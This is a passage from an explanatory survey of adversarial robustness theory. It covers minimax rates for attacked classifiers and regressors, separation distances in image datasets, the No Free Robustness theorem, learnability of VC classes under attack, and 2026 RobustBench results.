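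| Wang and colleagues' modified 1-nearest-neighbour classifier | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

Pruned nearest neighbours made about three more errors than ALPHA per test set of about 114 cases, and did worse at every radius. ALPHA and adversarial training differed by only half a case. The 100 splits reuse the same 569 tumours, so the standard errors understate how much the results might change with new patients. The experiment tested all methods against the same pool of attacks, which may have left out some that would have succeeded. It therefore gives good evidence that ALPHA is better than the two nearest-neighbour methods on these data, but does not settle whether ALPHA is better than the neural networks.

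### Attacks chosen without seeing the label

A weaker adversary does far less damage. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied test inputs that move a distance r in a random direction, and an attack that moves each input towards the opposite side of the true boundary. Neither depends on the learned classifier or on the label of the individual example. For β ≤ 1, the minimax rate in their setting is of order

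n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)),

and k-nearest neighbours achieve it with a suitable k.

The attack term is smaller when the adversary doesn't know the label, because pushing an input across the boundary then raises the probability of error by only |2η(x) − 1|, which is close to zero near the boundary. An adversary who sees the label moves only the examples that the classifier would get right, and causes an error every time.

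In the example with η(x) = x, the attack based on the true boundary raises the Bayes classifier's error by 2r², or 0.02 at r = 0.1. At the same r, random moves of the same length raise it by 0.01, and the worst-case attack raises it by 0.11. More generally, for smooth η in d dimensions, Xing and colleagues' formulas imply that the attack based on the true boundary adds 2d times as much error as random noise once r is large enough to dominate the error.

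A common idea is to add the same random noise to the training inputs. For small r, this does not help k-nearest neighbours, because the excess error is asymptotically the same whether the training inputs are noisy or clean.

### Predicting numbers instead of labels

In regression, the learner estimates a real-valued function f from noisy training outputs. Peng and Yang (2024) proved in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* that the best achievable worst-case error over all inputs is of the same order as the ordinary minimax error plus the largest change in f that the attack can cause.

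Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended this to average errors. The squared error compares the prediction at the attacked input with the true value at the original one, and its minimax rate is

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + r^(2·min(β, 1)).

The rate depends on the attack only through its maximum length r, if the adversary can move inputs by about that distance along some fixed direction. So an attack on a single coordinate is as harmful, up to a constant factor, as an attack on all coordinates with the same maximum length.

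As in classification, a low ordinary error does not ensure a low error under attack. An estimator could be badly wrong at eⁿ evenly spaced points on a line without affecting its ordinary average error, because single points have probability zero. But an adversary with a radius of only e^(−n) could reach one of these points from any input. The estimator that achieves the rate fits polynomials in cells whose width is of order r or n^(−1/(2β+d)), whichever is larger. In classification, r^(1/(β+1)) takes the place of r, and it is much larger than r when r is small.

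Small attacks do more harm in classification because a tiny move across the boundary causes a complete error, whereas in regression it changes f only slightly. For d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the settings compare as follows, again ignoring constants:

| Setting | Attack term | Radius at which it equals the statistical term, for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, worst-case attack | r^(3/4) | 0.002 |
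| Classification, attack chosen without seeing the label | r^(3/2) | 0.046 |
| Regression, squared error | r² | 0.046 |

### The cost of fitting noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise. In regression, some estimators that do this still achieve the minimax rate for ordinary error. Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that fitting the data exactly harms robustness, whatever the method.

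If an estimator passes through every training point, the adversary can move an input to the training point within r that has the largest noise. For normally distributed noise, this adds a term of order n·r^d to the minimax rate when n·r^d, roughly the number of training points within r, is small. If n·r^d stays above a positive constant, the error does not converge to zero. When n·r^d is much larger than log n, the error grows in proportion to log(n·r^d), so at a fixed radius more data makes the estimator worse. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with 1% of labels wrong got worse with more data for the same reason.

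With d = 1, β = 1 and 10,000 examples, convergence already fails at a radius of about 0.0001. Estimators that stay within a constant distance of the training outputs have this problem, but missing those outputs by a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n) avoids it.

In simulations, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary local polynomial estimator with a version that passes through all training points. In one case with r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary estimator's median error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised the other version's from 1.233 to 2.246.

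They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the median ordinary error rose from 0.595 to 0.681, while the median error under attack at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The last figure has a standard error of 1.213 over 100 random splits, so the size of the increase is uncertain. With seven inputs instead of two, the attack added relatively less error late in training. This fits the theory, because the same number of examples is more spread out in higher dimensions, so fewer are within the adversary's reach.

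## When accuracy and robustness can be had together

On an r-separated distribution, some classifier has perfect accuracy and perfect astuteness. A learner can still fail to find one if its sample is too small or its training algorithm is unsuitable. Whether such a classifier exists, whether it can be learned from the available data, and which algorithm to use are therefore separate questions, and for images the evidence on each differs.

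### Distances between classes in image data

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). For each image, they used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

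| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All these distances are more than twice the attack radius, as r-separation requires.

The figures leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5, and another image is very noisy. Yang and colleagues removed these three of the 73,257 training examples. In Restricted ImageNet they ignored three pairs of duplicates with different labels and two noisy images. Because of such duplicates, the distributions cannot be exactly separated at any radius, but a classifier can still be astute at all but three of the SVHN training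 examples.

### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues also prove that separation allows a robust classifier whose scores change slowly. Let X_i be the set of all inputs with label i, and give each input x one score per class:

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i)/r.

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. It is astute at radius r for these reasons:

1. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any set by at most s, so each score changes by at most s/r. Such a function is called Lipschitz with constant 1/r. The general argument needs this property only within r of the data, where it is called local.
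2. An input has score 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class, because the classes are at least 2r apart.
3. After a move of at most r, the score for the right class is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. The right class therefore still has the lowest score, except for a possible tie when the classes are exactly 2r apart.

If the CIFAR-10 classes really were 0.212 apart, r would be 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 would then change each class's score by at most 0.29, while the correct class leads by at least 2. For two classes, the classifier built from these scores is the same as the neighbourhood-preserving classifier.

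Yang and colleagues use this result to answer Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict. In that distribution, one feature equals the label except for occasional errors, and many weaker features are normally distributed. The classes overlap, so the distribution is not separated. The same conflict need not occur in separated data.

The construction requires the complete sets X_i, which nobody knows. Replacing them with the training examples of each class gives the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be far less accurate.

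### From a sample to the distribution

A separated sample does not guarantee a separated distribution. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving every image a random label, and the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10. Both distances are still more than twice the attack radius, even though no classifier can predict random labels better than chance.

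The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the true ones. This average therefore mostly reflects how far apart images are in general. The smallest distances were larger with the true labels, which is some evidence that images from different classes are rarely very similar.

Small samples in high dimensions are usually separated whatever their labels. Suppose 1,000 inputs are drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, and each label is decided by a fair coin toss. The probability that two given inputs differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that the sample contains such a pair with different labels is about 1.5%, so more than 98% of samples are separated at r = 0.05. But no classifier has astuteness above 0.5 on this distribution.

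None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image, so with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of new images are. This result covers only distances between new images and training images, and two new images with different labels could be much closer to each other than to any training image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect robustness on the distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on test sets.

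They also trained networks with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Standard networks can therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, but these results are not evidence about images outside the training data.

### Images that no longer match their labels

Human judgements suggest that the measured distances overstate the separation of CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at r = 8/255 (about 0.031). The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team then classified the altered versions of those images. Average human accuracy would be 90.46% if people classified all the other images correctly.

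Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the altered images invalid, because these images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of them, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

Astuteness requires the original label everywhere within r, so a classifier that agrees with people about an invalid image counts as wrong. These images show that an image can be within 0.031 of one that people would label differently, even if the nearest image in the dataset with a different label is much farther away. They do not prove that the classes overlap, since an attack may create images that the distribution would never produce. The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three participants, and attacks designed to fool people might lower it.

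In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that uncertain labels and overlapping classes impose a much lower limit. They estimate the density of each class and average it over the region an adversary can reach. For CIFAR-10, they obtain an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the classifier is provably astute.

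This ceiling is doubtful because it depends on density estimates in 3,072 dimensions, and because Zhang and Sun's formula for the usual definition of robustness does not always give a lower bound on robust error. In the narrow-interval example at r = 0.02, the formula gives 0.178, but always predicting +1 has a robust error of 0.170. The formula assumes a boundary based on the averaged densities, whereas the r-optimal classifier can drop the interval.

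### The No Free Robustness theorem

Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more data than finding an accurate one. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove an extreme version of this, which they call No Free Robustness. For any sample size n, they construct a family of distributions with these properties:

- Each distribution has a classifier with perfect astuteness.
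- A simple learning rule has perfect ordinary accuracy on every distribution in the family.
- Every learning rule has an average astuteness below 51% over the family.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, so they form a random corner of a hypercube. A function φ gives each corner a label, and the family contains one distribution for every possible φ. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a very small number δ.

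A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always accurate, but an adversary can set this coordinate to 0 by moving the input a distance δ. The other coordinates also determine the label, and an attack shorter than 1 cannot change their signs, so a classifier that uses φ is perfectly astute. However, a training sample gives the value of φ only at the corners it contains. At any other corner both labels are equally likely, so a learner cannot do better than chance there once the adversary has set the last coordinate to 0.

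With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23 and the hypercube has about 4.2 million corners. The sample contains at most 1.2% of them, so the average astuteness is at most 50.6%.

### Why nearest neighbours can still be r-consistent

The theorem does not contradict the r-consistency of nearest neighbours on separated data, because r-consistency concerns a fixed distribution as n grows. Prach and Lampert instead fix n and then choose distributions too complex for a sample of that size.

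Differently labelled corners are more than 2 apart, so every distribution in the family is r-separated for r up to 1. At smaller radii, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is astute at each corner in its sample. For d = 23, about 19 million examples are enough to include 99% of the corners. For samples of that size, the theorem uses a different family, whose hypercube has about 2 billion corners.

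The theorem averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of them have no pattern. Real classes do have patterns, which a learner can use to classify inputs unlike any it has seen. But Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 does resemble their construction in one way. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them:

| Components used | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified robust test accuracy |
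|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| Both groups | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The two accuracy columns come from different networks, one trained for ordinary accuracy and one built for guaranteed robustness. The certified figures are for a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Like the last coordinate of the hypercube, the low-variance components are very useful for ordinary classification but too small to remain useful under attack.

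### How many examples nearest neighbours need

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs a training example close to almost every test input. Prach and Lampert give an upper bound on how many examples this takes in the d-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. If some classifier has perfect astuteness at radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up, are enough for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average astuteness of 99% at radius δ/2.

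The proof divides the cube into cells of side δ. A test input is safe if its cell contains a training example, because the nearest example with another label is at least 2δ away. For a cell with probability p, the chance that a test input falls in it and none of the n training examples do is at most p·e^(−np), which is never more than 1/(e·n). Summing over all cells bounds the failure probability at just under 1% when n is 37 times the number of cells.

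For uniformly distributed inputs, a simple calculation also gives a minimum. A training example is within δ of a given input with probability at most (2δ)^d, so it takes at least (1/(2δ))^d examples to have one such neighbour on average. For δ = 0.1, the two calculations give:

| Dimension | Examples needed for one neighbour within 0.1, on average | Examples that ensure 99% astuteness at r = 0.05 |
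|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 3.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 28 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 3,072 | 2 × 10²¹⁴⁷ | 4 × 10³⁰⁷³ |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but real images occupy only a small part of the cube. Prach and Lampert estimate that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions, based on how quickly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the sample grows. Halving that distance would still take about 270 million times as many images. They calculate that reducing it to about 1 in Euclidean distance would take at least 10³¹ images.

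Methods that rely on nearby examples cannot avoid this data requirement. Neural networks can also learn from more distant examples, and their accuracy under attack far exceeds chance even when trained on a tiny fraction of that data.

### Learning a classifier outside the class

Knowing that a good classifier belongs to a limited class can reduce the data a learner needs. Without an adversary, the relevant measure of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which its members can assign every combination of labels. If the VC dimension is finite, choosing the member with the fewest errors on a large enough sample comes close to the best in the class, and the same sample size works for every distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this strategy can fail under attack.

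The construction starts with 300 points far enough apart that the balls of radius r around them do not overlap. Each classifier predicts −1 at 100 weak spots and +1 everywhere else. Its weak spots lie in 100 different balls, never at the centre. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

If 200 of the points are chosen at random and all examples lie at these points with label +1, the classifier whose weak spots are all in the other 100 balls has zero robust error. But every classifier in the class fits the sample perfectly, and 100 examples cover at most half of the 200 points. Whichever classifier the learner picks, on average at least 50 of its weak spots lie in balls around the 200 points, so the average robust error is at least 25%.

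Always predicting +1 would solve this problem, but that classifier is not in the class. A learning rule is called proper if it must choose a classifier from the class, and improper if it can choose one outside it. Montasser and colleagues combine such examples for all sample sizes into a single class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper rule can learn robustly. They also prove that an improper rule can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, although the number of examples is sometimes exponential in that dimension.

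Adversarial training usually selects one network from a fixed class, so it could face the same limitation, although the proof does not establish this because it uses an artificial class. Nearest-neighbour classification after pruning does not have this limitation because it does not choose from a fixed class.

### How far training algorithms are to blame

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that adversarial examples are mostly due to the training algorithms, at least for non-parametric methods. The contrast between nearest neighbours and histograms on separated data supports this conclusion, but only in the large-sample limit. An r-consistent rule that needs 10³¹ images will not be robust on any existing dataset.

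For neural networks, Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 point to both causes. They trained the same network in several ways, including with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training:

| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
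| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

The algorithm matters greatly because ordinary training produces no robustness. TRADES also made the network's scores change much more slowly near the data, as in the Lipschitz construction. But adversarial training already makes the network resist attacks on most training images. The remaining problem is that this robustness does not carry over to new images.

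Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to training methods, while Prach and Lampert emphasise the amount of data. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but training longer on the same images helped much less. The two explanations are compatible, because a better algorithm may need fewer examples.

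The recent use of generated images makes the causes harder to separate. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them from generative models, and reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. If a generator was trained only on the original training images, its output contains no new information about the classes, so any improvement comes from making better use of the same data.

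### Image benchmarks in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. In July 2026, these were the most robust networks on its four leaderboards:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network without attack |
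|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four networks date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries. The comparison with the best ordinary networks partly reflects differences in architecture. Where Bunzel could match architectures exactly, robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the leaderboard. One ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the figures for ordinary ImageNet networks are for versions trained with the original recipes, not later improved ones.

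New training methods continue to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher accuracy than standard adversarial training, both with and without attacks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) changes the network itself, which improves robustness on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowers ordinary accuracy.

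Larger networks and more data alone are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how adversarial training improves with network size and with the number and quality of training images. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, close to estimated human accuracy. Reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips.
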